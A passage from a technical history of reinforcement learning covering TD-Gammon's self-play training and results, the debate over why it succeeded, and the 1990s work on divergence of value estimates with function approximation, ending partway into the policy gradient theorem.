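By 1992 there were convergence proofs for Q-learning with a table and for TD(λ) with weighted sums of the inputs, but none for a network with hidden units. REINFORCE could train such networks, but very slowly. Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center, tried training one with TD(λ) despite the lack of a proof. His backgammon program, TD-Gammon, became the best evidence of the 1990s that a neural network could learn a difficult task from delayed reward.

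### Why backgammon resisted search

Backgammon is a race between two players with 15 checkers each. The players move their checkers in opposite directions along a track of 24 places, called points, and roll two dice to determine how far. The first to take all their checkers off the board wins. An opponent who lands on a lone checker, called a blot, sends it back to the start. Two or more checkers on a point are safe and block the opponent. A win counts double, and is called a gammon, if the loser has not taken off any checkers. Either player can also offer to double the stakes during the game.

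Chess programs of the time played well by searching many moves ahead, but the dice make this impractical in backgammon. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, counted 21 different rolls and about 20 legal moves for each. This gives about 420 possibilities for each half-move (one player's turn), compared with 30 to 40 in chess. Looking four half-moves ahead would mean examining about 31 billion positions in backgammon, compared with 1.5 million in chess. Backgammon also has about 10²⁰ possible positions, too many for a complete table.

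A backgammon program therefore has to judge positions well without much search. Hans Berliner's BKG did this with a hand-built scoring formula, and in 1979 it won a short match against the world champion. Tesauro's first success, Neurogammon, learned from examples. He played 400 games against himself and used backpropagation to train networks to score each move he had chosen above every other legal move. The inputs included features he had designed, such as the strength of a blockade.

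Neurogammon easily won the backgammon event at the 1989 Computer Olympiad, but it was only a strong intermediate player. A program that imitates an expert also copies the expert's mistakes, and Tesauro pointed out that top players had abandoned many firmly held beliefs over the previous 20 years.

### From a board to a prediction

TD-Gammon used no expert moves. The network in its first version had 198 inputs, which encoded only the position of the checkers and whose turn it was. Each of the 24 points had four inputs for White's checkers and four for Black's, for a total of 192. Two more gave the number of checkers each side had waiting to re-enter after a hit, two gave the number each side had taken off, and two showed whose turn it was.

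Sutton and Barto describe the four inputs for each colour on a point. The first is 1 for a single checker, the second is 1 for two or more, and the third is 1 for exactly three. The fourth is (*n* − 3)/2 when the number of checkers, *n*, is above 3. One checker therefore appears as 1, 0, 0, 0, and five appear as 0, 1, 0, 1. Separate inputs allowed the network to weight one checker as a weakness and two as a strength, which a single weight on the number of checkers could not do. The coding involved little knowledge of backgammon, though Sutton and Barto note that it involved a good deal of knowledge about neural networks.

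The inputs feed a layer of up to 40 hidden units. These feed four outputs, which estimate each player's probability of winning an ordinary game and of winning a gammon. The largest network has about 8,000 weights to represent the values of 10²⁰ positions.

If the four outputs are *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃ and *p*₄, White's expected payoff is

*p*₁ + 2*p*₂ − *p*₃ − 2*p*₄.

With probabilities of 0.45, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.10, the expected payoff is 0.25 points. Another move might change them to 0.40, 0.19, 0.31 and 0.10. White would then win slightly less often, but the expected payoff would rise to 0.27 because more of its wins would be gammons.

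To choose a move, the program tries each legal move for the roll, feeds the resulting position to the network and takes the move with the best payoff for the side to play. It needs no *Q* values, because it can work out from the rules of the game which position each move leads to.

### Learning by self-play

The program learned by playing both sides of every game. After each half-move, it applied Sutton's TD(λ) rule to each of the four outputs, using backpropagation to compute the gradients, and added up the resulting changes to each weight. It did not use discounting.

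In *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, Tesauro (1992) set the step size α to 0.1 and the trace's decay factor λ to 0.7. Suppose an estimate of White's chances rises from 0.50 to 0.58 after a half-move. The algorithm uses the full difference of 0.08 to correct the estimate for the previous position. For the positions two and five half-moves before that one, it uses 49% (0.7²) and 17% (0.7⁵) of the difference. Much of any single difference comes from luck with the dice, which averages out over many games. Larger values of λ made the play worse and smaller ones had little effect, so Tesauro later set λ to 0, which needs less computation.

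The network's weights started at random, so it played its first games at random. These games often lasted hundreds or even thousands of half-moves before one side won almost by accident, compared with 50 to 60 in a normal game. Tesauro had reasons to expect failure. The network was learning the value of its own play, which changed whenever the weights changed, and it might settle on a poor strategy that looked consistent as long as both sides followed it. He trained a network on the whole game only as a baseline for more sensible methods.

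Tesauro had started with simpler tasks. In the last phase of the game, when both sides are only taking checkers off, conventional programs can calculate the exact chances of winning, so he could check the network's estimates against them. The estimates were typically off by about 10 percentage points, yet the network chose moves well, even though the choice often depends on a difference of 1 point or less. In Tesauro's example, two moves have true winning chances of 0.846 and 0.840. A network that rates them 0.719 and 0.621 is far off but still picks the better move, which a much more accurate network would miss if it rated them 0.842 and 0.843.

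The legal moves for a given roll lead to similar positions, so the network tends to make similar errors on all of them, and these errors largely cancel when the moves are compared. TD learning trains the network to make accurate predictions, which is a different goal from choosing good moves. In the same experiments, longer training kept improving the predictions, but the choice of moves got worse after several tens of thousands of games.

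### What the network learned from the bare board

The baseline turned out to be the main result. During the first few thousand games, the network learned to hit blots, avoid leaving its own and build new points. It learned more sophisticated ideas after several tens of thousands of games. The best network had 40 hidden units and trained for 200,000 games, which took two weeks on an IBM workstation.

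Tesauro tested the network in 10,000 games against Gammontool, a Sun Microsystems program typical of commercial software. Human beginners win about 40% of games against Gammontool, good intermediate players about 60% and experts about 75%. The network won about 1% before training and 66.2% after. An identical network trained on more than 15,000 positions with expert moves won 59.4% against Gammontool and 45% against the self-taught network. The self-taught network won exactly half of 10,000 games against Neurogammon, which had hand-made features. Boyan (1992) wrote his own version of the method for a master's thesis at Cambridge and confirmed Tesauro's results.

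The expert-trained network was better at predicting which move an expert would choose. Its weakness was that it had learned a blocking style, which often led to complicated positions it couldn't evaluate. The self-taught network preferred racing and direct attack, and it had practised the positions that this style produced.

When Tesauro examined the hidden units, he found that one measured roughly who was ahead in the race, and another the chances of a successful attack. Samuel had hoped for a program that could invent its own features, but his checkers player had to choose from a list he supplied.

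The network played worst in the final race, close to the reward, and better early in the game. If distance from the reward were the main obstacle, one would expect the opposite. (This weakness did not affect the scores in the Gammontool tests, because Gammontool's own routine played the race for both sides.) Tesauro concluded that what the network could easily represent mattered more than the delay before the reward. He also roughly estimated how much training was needed. A game reveals one or two bits of information, and several thousand weights need perhaps four to eight bits each, which suggests tens of thousands of games, regardless of their length.

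### Features, search and grandmasters

Tesauro next gave the self-taught network Neurogammon's features as extra inputs. The conference version of his *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* reports that a network with these features, 80 hidden units and over 25,000 weights trained for more than 300,000 games. It won 73% of its games against Gammontool and almost 60% against Neurogammon.

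Together with the earlier tests, this lets readers compare what self-play and the features each contributed. Each figure is the share of games won against Gammontool.

| How the program learned | Raw board only | With hand-made features |
|---|---|---|
| From expert moves | 59.4% | 65% (Neurogammon) |
| From self-play | 66.2% | 73% |

Features added about six or seven percentage points and self-play about seven or eight. The comparison isn't exact, because the network in the bottom right corner was also larger and trained for longer, and Neurogammon combined several networks. Even so, using both features and self-play worked better than using either alone.

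Later versions also looked further ahead when choosing a move, though this did not change how the network learned. Versions 2.0 and 2.1 first ranked the legal moves as before. For the best four or five, they considered each of the opponent's 21 possible rolls, assumed the opponent would make the best reply, and averaged the results. This took about 2,000 evaluations per move. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 looked another half-move ahead.

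| Version | Hidden units | Training games | Hand-made features | Half-moves of lookahead | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 (1991) | 40 | 200,000 | no | 1 | Neurogammon | even over 10,000 games |
| 1.0 (1991) | 80 | 300,000 | yes | 1 | Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel, Malcolm Davis | −13 points in 51 games |
| 2.0 (1992) | 40 | 800,000 | yes | 2 | Kent Goulding, Kit Woolsey and others | −7 points in 38 games |
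| 2.1 (1993) | 80 | 1.5 million | yes | 2 | Robertie | −1 point in 40 games |
| 3.0 (1995) | 80 or 160 | 1.5 million | yes | 3 | Neil Kazaross | +6 points in 20 games |
| 3.1 (1998) | 160 | over 6 million | yes | 3 | Davis | −8 points in 100 games |

Sutton and Barto give 300,000 training games for version 0.0, but Tesauro's own papers give 200,000. Sutton and Barto also give both 80 and 160 as the number of hidden units in version 3.0.

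The trend is clear, but the individual results mean little. A single gammon at doubled stakes is worth four points, more than the margin of the 40-game session with Robertie. In the 1998 match, which TD-Gammon lost by eight points, one bad decision to double cost it 32. TD-Gammon had never trained with doubling, and Tesauro had added a standard formula for doubling decisions after training.

Robertie, a former world champion who judged the program by its moves as well as its scores, estimated that TD-Gammon 1.0 would lose 0.2 to 0.25 points per game to world-class players. On the same scale, BKG would have lost 0.3 to 0.4 points, the best earlier commercial program 0.66, and most commercial programs more than a point. By 1995 he thought version 2.1 was within a few hundredths of a point of the best humans, and he would favour it in a long session because it never got tired.

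The contribution of search is harder to isolate because most versions changed several things at once. Version 3.0 was estimated to be 0.07 to 0.08 points per game better than version 2.1. If the two had the same number of hidden units, almost all of that gain came from the extra half-move of search. The gain is small compared with version 1.0's lead of 0.4 points or more over the best commercial program, so most of TD-Gammon's strength came from the network.

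### How experts changed their openings

Backgammon players could test the program's moves with rollouts, in which a computer plays a position to the end thousands of times with different dice rolls and averages the results. Comparing the rollouts of two moves shows which is better and by how much.

The best-known case concerns opening rolls of 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1. For about 30 years, almost every expert had used the 1 to move a checker from the 6 point to the 5 point, a move called slotting. The checker is alone there, and 15 of the opponent's 36 possible rolls hit it, but if it survives, the player can usually cover it with a second checker and hold a valuable point. In 1992 Robertie published a rollout in which TD-Gammon did better by separating the two checkers furthest from home, which is called splitting. A few leading players tried splitting and won tournaments, and in 1995 Tesauro reported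 that slotting had almost disappeared from tournament play. Slotting has since come back for the 2-1, so the early conclusion against it was too broad.

In another case, Joe Sylvester, then the world's highest-rated player, rolled 4-4 in the final of the 1988 World Cup and made a move that three expert commentators approved. TD-Gammon rated advancing his two rear checkers higher, and its rollout estimated the advantage at nearly a tenth of a point.

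These rollouts have an obvious weakness because they used TD-Gammon to evaluate its own moves. But averaging over thousands of complete games corrects many of the network's errors in evaluating the starting position, and players had found that even intermediate programs gave reliable rollouts in most ordinary positions. The tournament results were also independent evidence. Tesauro published a much larger rollout analysis in 2002. As Sutton and Barto summarize it, version 3.1 had a lopsided advantage over top humans in moving the checkers and a slight edge in doubling.

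Woolsey, one of the world's top-ranked players, thought TD-Gammon's judgement was far better than his own in vague positions where the choice was between a bold move and a safe one. He still had the advantage in technical positions that a person can calculate. Chess computers, by contrast, were brilliant at calculation but weak in unclear positions.

IBM never sold TD-Gammon as a separate product, but other programmers copied its method in JellyFish (1994), Snowie (1998) and the free GNU Backgammon. *The neural net backgammon programs*, a web page on game learning, rates the best of them as world-class and finds the same strength in judgement and weakness in technique as in TD-Gammon. The programs that players study with today use TD-Gammon's basic design, which combines a self-taught network that evaluates positions with a shallow search. Rollouts by such programs produced today's opening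 tables.

### Was it the learning or the game?

No theory explained TD-Gammon's success. In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair (1998) argued that the success came mostly from self-play and the nature of backgammon, and tested this by replacing TD learning with about the simplest method possible.

They used a network much like Tesauro's, with 20 hidden units and 3,980 weights, all starting at zero. At each step, they added random noise to the weights to make a challenger, and the champion and challenger played a few pairs of games. Each pair used the same dice, with the sides reversed, to reduce the effect of luck. At first, the challenger had to win three games out of four. If it did, the champion moved slightly towards it:

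champion ← 0.95 × champion + 0.05 × challenger.

The small step limited the change to a good champion when a challenger won by luck. As learning went on, the requirement was raised so that the challenger had to win five games out of six, and then seven out of eight. Only the results of whole games affect the weights, and the method uses no predictions, TD error or backpropagation.

After 100,000 rounds, the champion won about 40% of its games against Pubeval, a public program that Tesauro had trained on expert choices. The best network eventually reached 45%. Pollack and Blair believed this was about the level of Tesauro's 1992 networks, which had never played Pubeval. When they repeated the run ten times with the same schedule for raising the requirement, only one network was competitive. All ten were competitive when the requirement rose only after challengers had begun to win often enough.

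Their explanation was that the outcome of a backgammon game stays uncertain for a long time. They played out sample positions from the champion's games and found that as long as the two sides could still hit each other, the probability of winning usually stayed between about 15% and 85%, so nearly every move could affect the result. In Monopoly, by contrast, an early lead tends to grow, and a learner gains very little from the losing player's later decisions.

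They also thought backgammon prevents what they called mediocre stable states, in which two copies of a learner avoid exposing each other's weaknesses by always playing for a draw or repeating a narrow kind of game. Backgammon has no draws, and the dice keep forcing players into new positions. A further experiment supported the role of self-play, since networks that learned against a fixed opponent, weak or strong, ended up worse than networks whose opponent improved along with them.

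In *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, Tesauro (1998) called the success of such a simple method surprising and worth studying, but denied that it matched his own. He ran his 1992 networks against Pubeval for 10,000 games each.

| Network | Share of games won against Pubeval |
|---|---|
| Hill-climbing, 20 hidden units | 40–45% |
| TD learning, 10 hidden units | 50.7% |
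| TD learning, 20 hidden units | 55.7% |
| TD learning, 40 hidden units | 60.2% |

He calculated that the gap between the two networks with 20 hidden units was worth 400 to 550 rating points, about the difference between an average tournament player and a world-class one. If anything, the test was unfair to the TD network, because it had learned to play for gammons as well as wins and only wins counted here.

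Tesauro suspected that hill-climbing had found only a linear solution, in which each checker contributes the same amount to the score regardless of the rest of the board. Pubeval consists of two weighted sums, one for races and one for everything else, so a network that made good use of its hidden units should have beaten it. When he repeated the hill-climbing experiment, his best network won 41% of its games against Pubeval, and its weights were still very small when it stopped improving. With small weights, each unit stays on the nearly straight part of its S-shaped curve, so the network computes little more than a weighted sum.

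Tesauro's figures refute the claim of equal skill, but much of Pollack and Blair's case still holds. A method with no credit assignment within a game would fail at most tasks of this size, yet in backgammon it won 40% of its games against Pubeval. Almost any method could probably learn a decent linear strategy in backgammon, while further improvement required TD learning with backpropagation. The need for TD learning with backpropagation is itself uncertain. *GP-Gammon* (2005) used artificial evolution to produce programs that won 58% of 1,000 games against Pubeval, close to the best of the 1992 networks. These were evolved programs rather than networks with evolved weights, so hill-climbing's failure may have been specific to that method.

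### Dice, smoothness and easy first steps

Tesauro also attributed much of TD learning's success to backgammon itself. TD-Gammon always played the move it rated highest, which in most problems would leave a learner stuck with its early mistakes. In backgammon, the dice provided the exploration it would otherwise have lacked. They also ensured that even random games ended, since checkers move backwards only when an opponent hits them. In a game without dice, two random players might repeat positions forever and never reach a reward.

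Dice also make the value function smoother. In chess, the true value of a position under perfect play is a win, a draw or a loss, and moving one pawn by one square can change it completely. In backgammon, the value is an expected payoff, and a small change in the position usually changes it only a little. This suits a neural network, which gives similar outputs for similar inputs.

Finally, the easiest things to learn in backgammon are useful. Tesauro found that the network first learned rules such as "blots are bad" and "points are good", which a weighted sum of the inputs can express. These rules were enough to beat typical human beginners. The network learned exceptions that depend on the rest of the board only later. For example, holding the 7 point is valuable while a player still has checkers to bring home, but it becomes a liability once all of them are home.

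### Chess, Go, lifts and schedules

Chess and Go lack all three advantages, and researchers who tried the same method on them had less success. The value of a chess piece depends heavily on the pieces around it, so a program that judged positions by a weighted sum of the raw board would play very poorly. A group led by Nicol Schraudolph trained Go networks with TD learning and introduced the missing randomness by choosing moves probabilistically instead of always taking the best one. Sebastian Thrun's chess program learned by playing against GNU Chess. In 1995 Tesauro called the early results of both encouraging, but Matthews (2006) wrote in *Using Temporal Difference Learning to Train Players of Nondeterministic Board Games* that the attempts at chess and Go had had little success. The method worked better in Othello, which also has no dice. Jean-François Isabelle's self-taught network convincingly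 beat a conventional Othello program of intermediate to advanced strength.

KnightCap, by Jonathan Baxter, Andrew Tridgell and Lex Weaver, achieved the decade's best chess result with TD learning by modifying TD-Gammon's method. It applied TD learning to the positions at the end of a deep search, much as Samuel's checkers program had used backed-up scores. It started with sensible values for the pieces and played people on an internet server, whose different styles provided some of the variety that dice provide in backgammon. Its rating rose from about 1650 to about 2100 in 308 games, which is the level of a strong club player and far below the best chess programs of the time. No Go program matched the best human players until AlphaGo.

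Outside games, the two best-known successes of the 1990s were in scheduling and control. Wei Zhang and Thomas Dietterich used TD(λ) to schedule the preparation of payloads for NASA's space shuttle. Their program started with a schedule that required more workers or equipment than were available and repaired it step by step, using a neural network to evaluate each intermediate schedule. It found better schedules than the hand-designed repair method they compared it with.

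Robert Crites and Barto trained a controller for four lifts in a simulated ten-storey building, a problem with more than 10²² states. Each lift had its own Q-learning network, and all four received the same reward, which depended on how long passengers had waited. For each lift, the decisions of the other three were noise, much as the outputs of other units had been for each hidden unit that Anderson trained with reward. In simulation, the system still beat the best conventional methods that Crites and Barto knew of.

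Pollack and Blair suggested that these tasks, like backgammon, may be forgiving of mistakes. A lift that goes to the wrong floor makes some people wait, but new passengers keep arriving and the next decision still matters. All of these programs also had a simulator, so their experience was limited only by computing power. The lift controller trained for about 60,000 simulated hours, equivalent to almost seven years in a real building.

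## Diverging value estimates and the return to policies, 1993 to 2004

TD-Gammon suggested a simple recipe: take a method that works with a table and replace the table with a neural network. Justin Boyan, who had confirmed Tesauro's results, and Andrew Moore, both at Carnegie Mellon University, thought the lack of similar successes in other games might be a sign of a general problem. In their 1995 paper *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, they tried the recipe on problems far easier than backgammon and found that it often failed.

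### Simple tasks that failed

Their method was value iteration with one change. Each sweep computed new values for a sample of states and fitted a formula to them, and the next sweep took its values from that formula. In the simplest task, an agent moves around a square with sides of length 1 and has to reach the top right corner. Each step is 0.05 long and costs 0.5. The lowest possible cost from the point (*x*, *y*) is 20 − 10*x* − 10*y*, so the true value function is a sloping plane.

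A quadratic function can represent a plane exactly, but the values still diverged because it couldn't fit the values from the intermediate sweeps. After 12 sweeps from a start at zero, each value is the lowest cost of any 12-step path, which is 6 over most of the square and falls towards zero only near the goal. A quadratic surface can't be flat in the middle and bend down in only one corner, so the best fit was also too low in the opposite corner. In the next sweep, moving away from the goal therefore appeared to lower the expected cost, which reduced the values in that corner further and produced a policy that was the reverse of the correct one.

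Boyan and Moore also tried a square with puddles that carried a penalty for crossing them, and a car that sometimes had to reverse up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another.

| Task | Linear formula | Quadratic formula | Local regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | right by luck | diverged | converged | right by luck |
| Square with puddles | – | – | diverged | diverged |
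| Car on a hill | – | – | converged | diverged |

"Right by luck" means that the values were wrong along the way but the final policy was correct. The linear formula needed more than 500 sweeps to reach that policy. Local regression, which fits a separate small formula around each point, diverged on the puddles even though it could represent the correct values almost perfectly, so being able to represent the right answer does not prevent divergence.

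Boyan and Moore blamed bootstrapping. Their algorithm, Grow-Support, works outwards from the goal. It adds a state to its training examples only after a simulation of the current policy from that state reaches the goal at about the predicted cost. The values therefore come from the costs of complete simulated paths instead of other estimates. Grow-Support found near-optimal policies for every combination in the table, though only on deterministic problems.

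In *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, a reply to Boyan and Moore's paper of the same main title, Sutton (1995) reported good results with bootstrapping on all of their control tasks. He covered the state space with several overlapping grids and estimated values by adding one weight from each, so an update mainly affected nearby states. He also updated states as the agent visited them instead of sweeping over a fixed sample. When he replaced bootstrapping with complete outcomes, performance got worse. Because he changed both how values were represented and which states were updated, his experiments could not show which change mattered.

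### The smallest diverging case

Value estimates can diverge in an example with two states and one weight, *w*. The formula gives the first state a value of *w* and the second a value of 2*w*. The first state always leads to the second, and all rewards are zero, so the true values are zero and *w* = 0 represents them exactly.

Suppose *w* starts at 10, γ is 0.9, the step size α is 0.1, and the learner updates only the first state. The TD error is 0 + 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 8, so *w* rises to 10.8. But the second state uses the same weight, so its value rises from 20 to 21.6, and the next error is 8.64. In general, each update gives

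*w* ← *w* + α(2γ*w* − *w*) = [1 + α(2γ − 1)]*w*.

Each update multiplies *w* by 1.08, and after 100 updates *w* is about 22,000. The growth occurs whenever γ is above 0.5, and a smaller step size only slows it. If the values were stored in a table, raising the first state's value would not change the second's, and the error would shrink.

Updating the second state as well can stop the growth. Suppose the second state leads to the end of the episode with a reward of 0. Its TD error is −2*w*, and its value changes twice as fast as *w*, so the update lowers *w* by 0.1 × 2*w* × 2 = 0.4*w*. The first update raises *w* to 10.8, and the second then lowers it to 6.48. An agent that learns about the policy it follows makes both updates and soon brings *w* close to zero. An off-policy learner may make only the first, because its behaviour in the second state may give no information about the policy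 it is evaluating.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, showed in 1996 that a better fit doesn't solve the problem. In their version, the second state leads back to itself. Each sweep computes new values for both states and then chooses the *w* that fits them best, as in Boyan and Moore's method. The new *w* is 6γ/5 times the old one, so it grows without limit if γ is above 5/6. With γ at 0.9, the factor is again 1.08. But an agent in this process would spend almost all its time in the second state, and a fit that weighted the states by that time would multiply *w* by about 0.9 per sweep.

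### Baird's counterexample

In 1995 Leemon Baird, of the US Air Force Academy, published a complete problem with the same fault. Sutton and Barto describe a version with seven states and two actions. One action always leads to the seventh state, and the other leads to one of the first six at random. All rewards are zero. The task is to evaluate the policy that always goes to the seventh state, but the agent takes that action only one time in seven, so it visits all the states equally often. The estimated values of the first six states are 2*w*₁ + *w*₈, 2*w*₂ + *w*₈ and so on, and that of the seventh is *w*₇ + 2*w*₈.

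Suppose *w*₇ starts at 10 and the other weights at 1, with γ at 0.99. The first six states then have estimated values of 3, and the seventh has an estimated value of 12. The errors are 0.99 × 12 − 3 = 8.88 for each of the first six states and 0.99 × 12 − 12 = −0.12 for the seventh. The six large errors all raise *w*₈, which counts once in the value of each of the first six states but twice in the value of the seventh. After a sweep that averages the seven updates and uses a step size of 0.01, the first six values are about 3.13 and the seventh is about 12.15. The errors of the first six states have grown from 8.88 to about 8.90, and they keep growing.

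The formula does not cause the divergence, because its eight weights can represent any set of values for the seven states. Chance does not cause it either, because the sweep in this calculation averages over all outcomes, as dynamic programming does. Sutton and Barto point out that changing only how often each state is updated makes the method converge. Under the policy being evaluated, the agent spends its time in the seventh state, where the error is −0.01 times the value, so updates there shrink the value.

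### Learning from the states a policy visits

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that TD(λ) converges when it learns from the states that a policy actually visits. Their theorem covers a fixed policy, one continuing run through the states, and values that are weighted sums of features. The features must be linearly independent of one another, but there can be far fewer features than states, which Sutton's 1988 theorem did not allow. With suitably shrinking step sizes, the weights converge with probability one, and the final values *V*_w satisfy

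‖*V*_w − *V*‖ ≤ [(1 − λγ)/(1 − γ)] × ‖*V*_best − *V*‖,

where *V* is the true value function and *V*_best is the closest that the formula can come to it. The double bars stand for a root-mean-square error in which each state counts in proportion to how often the agent visits it.

The proof depends on these proportions. In the earlier example of ten states that all lead to the first, a sweep increased the ordinary distance from the solution. But an agent in that process would soon spend all its time in the first state, so only that state counts in the weighted distance, which a sweep with γ at 0.8 reduces from 1 to 0.8. More generally, a sweep for a fixed policy averages over next states, and in the long run the next states occur with the same frequencies as the present ones. The averaging therefore can't increase the weighted distance, and discounting shrinks it by a factor of γ. Fitting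 the formula to the new values doesn't increase the distance either if the fit uses the same weighting, but it can with another weighting, as in the case of *w* and 2*w*.

If the formula can represent the true values, the right-hand side is zero and TD(λ) finds them. Otherwise the bound tightens as λ rises. With γ at 0.9, the final error is at most 10 times the smallest possible error when λ is 0, at most 5.5 times when λ is 0.5, and equal to it when λ is 1. In *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, a shorter account of the work, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy took this as a strong hint that higher values of λ give more accurate answers, although experiments had often found that lower values learn faster. The bound is also looser than it needs to be. The difference between *V*_best and *V* is perpendicular to every function the formula can represent, so by Pythagoras's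 theorem the factor for λ = 0 falls from 10 to 1/√(1 − γ²), or about 2.3.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also proved a converse. For any sampling frequencies chosen without regard to the process, TD learning diverges for some process and some linear formula when γ is close enough to 1. They thanked Sutton for pointing out that their 1996 counterexample would fail if the learner sampled states from an actual run. Their convergence theorem supports Sutton's side of the argument with Boyan and Moore, since it shows that bootstrapping is safe for linear prediction when the states come from following the policy.

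TD-Gammon met that condition but not two others, because its network was not linear and its policy kept changing. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed a nonlinear formula with one weight, in which the values of three states spiral outward as the weight grows. TD learning diverged on it even with on-policy data. They called the example somewhat contrived and left open whether the same could happen with a neural network. A changing policy causes a milder problem. Geoffrey Gordon found that SARSA with a linear formula can switch back and forth between policies forever, although he later showed that its weights stay within a bounded region.

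### The deadly triad

Sutton and Barto call the dangerous combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy training the "deadly triad". Off-policy training here includes sweeping evenly over all the states, so Boyan and Moore's experiments had all three elements. TD-Gammon bootstrapped with a neural network but learned from positions that its own play produced. This probably helped it succeed, along with the dice and the smoothness of backgammon.

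According to Sutton and Barto, a learner can avoid instability if it has only two of the three elements. This is true for linear formulas but not for every formula, since the spiral example diverges with only function approximation and bootstrapping. Q-learning with a network has all three elements by design. Sutton and Barto knew of no case in which it had diverged while the agent usually took the action with the highest estimate, but nobody had proved that it couldn't.

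Each element is hard to give up. Large problems require function approximation. Without bootstrapping, an agent has to store its experience until the return is known, and it often learns more slowly. Without off-policy training, an agent can still use SARSA, but it cannot learn about many policies from the same stream of experience.

Another way to prevent divergence is to restrict the formula used to estimate values. *Stable Function Approximation in Dynamic Programming*, a 1995 paper by Gordon, proved convergence for formulas such as nearest-neighbour averages. If every estimate is an average of the new values at sample states, the fit can't increase the largest error, and the usual proof for value iteration still works. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, because they can produce values outside the range of their training examples.

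### Baird's remedy and its cost

The ordinary TD update treats *r* + γ*V*(*s′*) as a fixed target, although changing the weights also changes *V*(*s′*). Baird proposed following the true slope of the squared error δ² instead, which gives the residual-gradient rule:

Δ*w* = −αδ ∂δ/∂*w* = αδ[∂*V*(*s*)/∂*w* − γ ∂*V*(*s′*)/∂*w*].

In the two-state example, δ is 0.8*w* and its slope is 0.8, so an update changes *w* by −0.1 × 0.8*w* × 0.8 = −0.064*w*. Each update now multiplies *w* by 0.936, so *w* shrinks toward zero. *Deep Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that such methods converge to a local minimum under mild conditions, even with off-policy data and nonlinear formulas, while the usual methods for deep networks lack this guarantee.

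However, the values that minimize the error may not be the true ones. If the owner of the workshop always repairs a worn machine, the true values are 30 for a good machine and 20 for a worn one. Even with these values, running a good machine gives a TD error of +4 if it stays good and −4 if it wears out. Baird's rule, applied to single experiences, also reduces these chance errors, so it settles on about 29.3 and 21.3, even if the owner stores the two values separately in a table.

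To correct this, the learner needs two independent samples of the next state, one to compute δ and the other to compute its slope. A simulator can return to the earlier state and draw again, but the owner of a real machine sees only one outcome, because the machine either wears out or stays good.

Even two samples do not always lead to correct values. In one of Sutton and Barto's examples, episodes begin in one of two equally likely states that look identical to the learner. One leads to state B and then a reward of 1, and the other leads to state C and then a reward of 0. TD learning correctly values the starting states at ½, B at 1 and C at 0. The residual-gradient rule values B at ¾ and C at ¼, because moving them towards ½ reduces the total squared error. Sutton and Barto also report that the residual-gradient rule is much slower than TD learning in practice.

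### What later theory settled

In 2009 Sutton and several colleagues introduced gradient-TD methods, which follow the slope of a different error. These methods apply the Bellman update to the current values, find the closest values that the formula can represent, and measure their distance from the current ones. With a linear formula, this distance usually reaches zero at the solution TD learning would find if it converged. A second set of weights estimates the average TD error, so the methods don't need a second sample of the next state. Emphatic-TD methods instead change the size of each update to restore the stability of on-policy learning.

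Both approaches can make off-policy prediction stable when values are estimated with linear formulas. But in 2018 Sutton and Barto still judged that off-policy learning had weaker theory and less satisfying experimental results than on-policy learning.

Counterexamples like Baird's show that no convergence guarantee can cover Q-learning with every formula for estimating values, so later researchers have looked for conditions that rule out divergence. In 2024 Matteo Gallici and colleagues proved that TD learning can converge with off-policy data if the network rescales the outputs of its layers to a standard range and has suitable regularization, which discourages large weights. The proof applies only to particular network designs, so other networks may still diverge.

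### The policy gradient theorem

Value-based methods have another weakness even when they don't diverge. If an agent always takes the action with the highest *Q*, a tiny change in one estimate can switch the action and send the agent to different states. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, identified these jumps as a main obstacle to proofs of convergence. They returned to adjusting the policy's weights θ, as REINFORCE does, because a small change in those weights changes behaviour only slightly.

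The obvious difficulty is that a change in policy has two effects. It changes how often the agent takes each action in a given state, which the agent can calculate, but it also changes how often the agent reaches each state, which depends on unknown probabilities. The policy gradient theorem gives the slope of the expected return *J* without needing the second effect:

∂*J*/∂θ = Σ *d*(*s*) Σ *Q*(*s*, *a*) ∂π(*a* | *s*)/∂θ.

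The first sum runs over states and the second over actions. *d*(*s*) is the expected number of visits to state *s*, with later visits discounted. The formula contains *d*(*s*) but not its slope.

The proof starts from *V*(*s*) = Σ π(*a* | *s*) *Q*(*s*, *a*). By the product rule, the slope of *V*(*s*) has a part that comes from the change in π and a part that comes from the change in *Q*. Since *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state, and θ affects only the latter, the result is

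∂*V*(*s*)/∂θ = *g*(*s*) + γ × the expected value of ∂*V*(*s′*)/∂θ,

where *g*(*s*) = Σ *Q*(*s*, *a*) ∂π(*a* | *s*)/∂θ. This has the same form as the Bellman equation for a fixed policy, with *g*(*s*) in place of the reward. Its solution is therefore the discounted total of *g*(*s*) over all the states the agent is expected to visit, which is the theorem. The slope of *d*(*s*) drops out because *Q* already accounts for where each action leads.

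The workshop example confirms the formula. Suppose the owner repairs a worn machine with probability *p* = 0.5. With γ at 0.8, a good machine is worth 28 and a worn one 17, and for a worn machine the *Q* values are 18.4 for repairing and 15.6 for running. Starting from a worn machine, the discounted visits to the worn state add up to 3, so the slope with respect to *p* should be 3 × (18.4 − 15.6) = 8.4. Raising *p* by 0.01 should then add about 0.084 to the worn machine's value, and solving the equations again with *p* at 0.51 does raise it from 17 to about 17.083. The machine is also worn less of the time when *p* is higher, but the formula needs no separate term for that change.

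Sutton and colleagues credit Peter Marbach and John Tsitsiklis with an earlier version of the result for average reward per step, and note that Williams's theory can be read as implying it. They went further by showing how a learned critic fits into the result.

### A critic in place of returns

A learned function *f*(*s*, *a*) would be a less noisy estimate of *Q* than the returns that REINFORCE uses, but its errors might point the policy in the wrong direction. Sutton and colleagues found a form of *f* for which this cannot happen:

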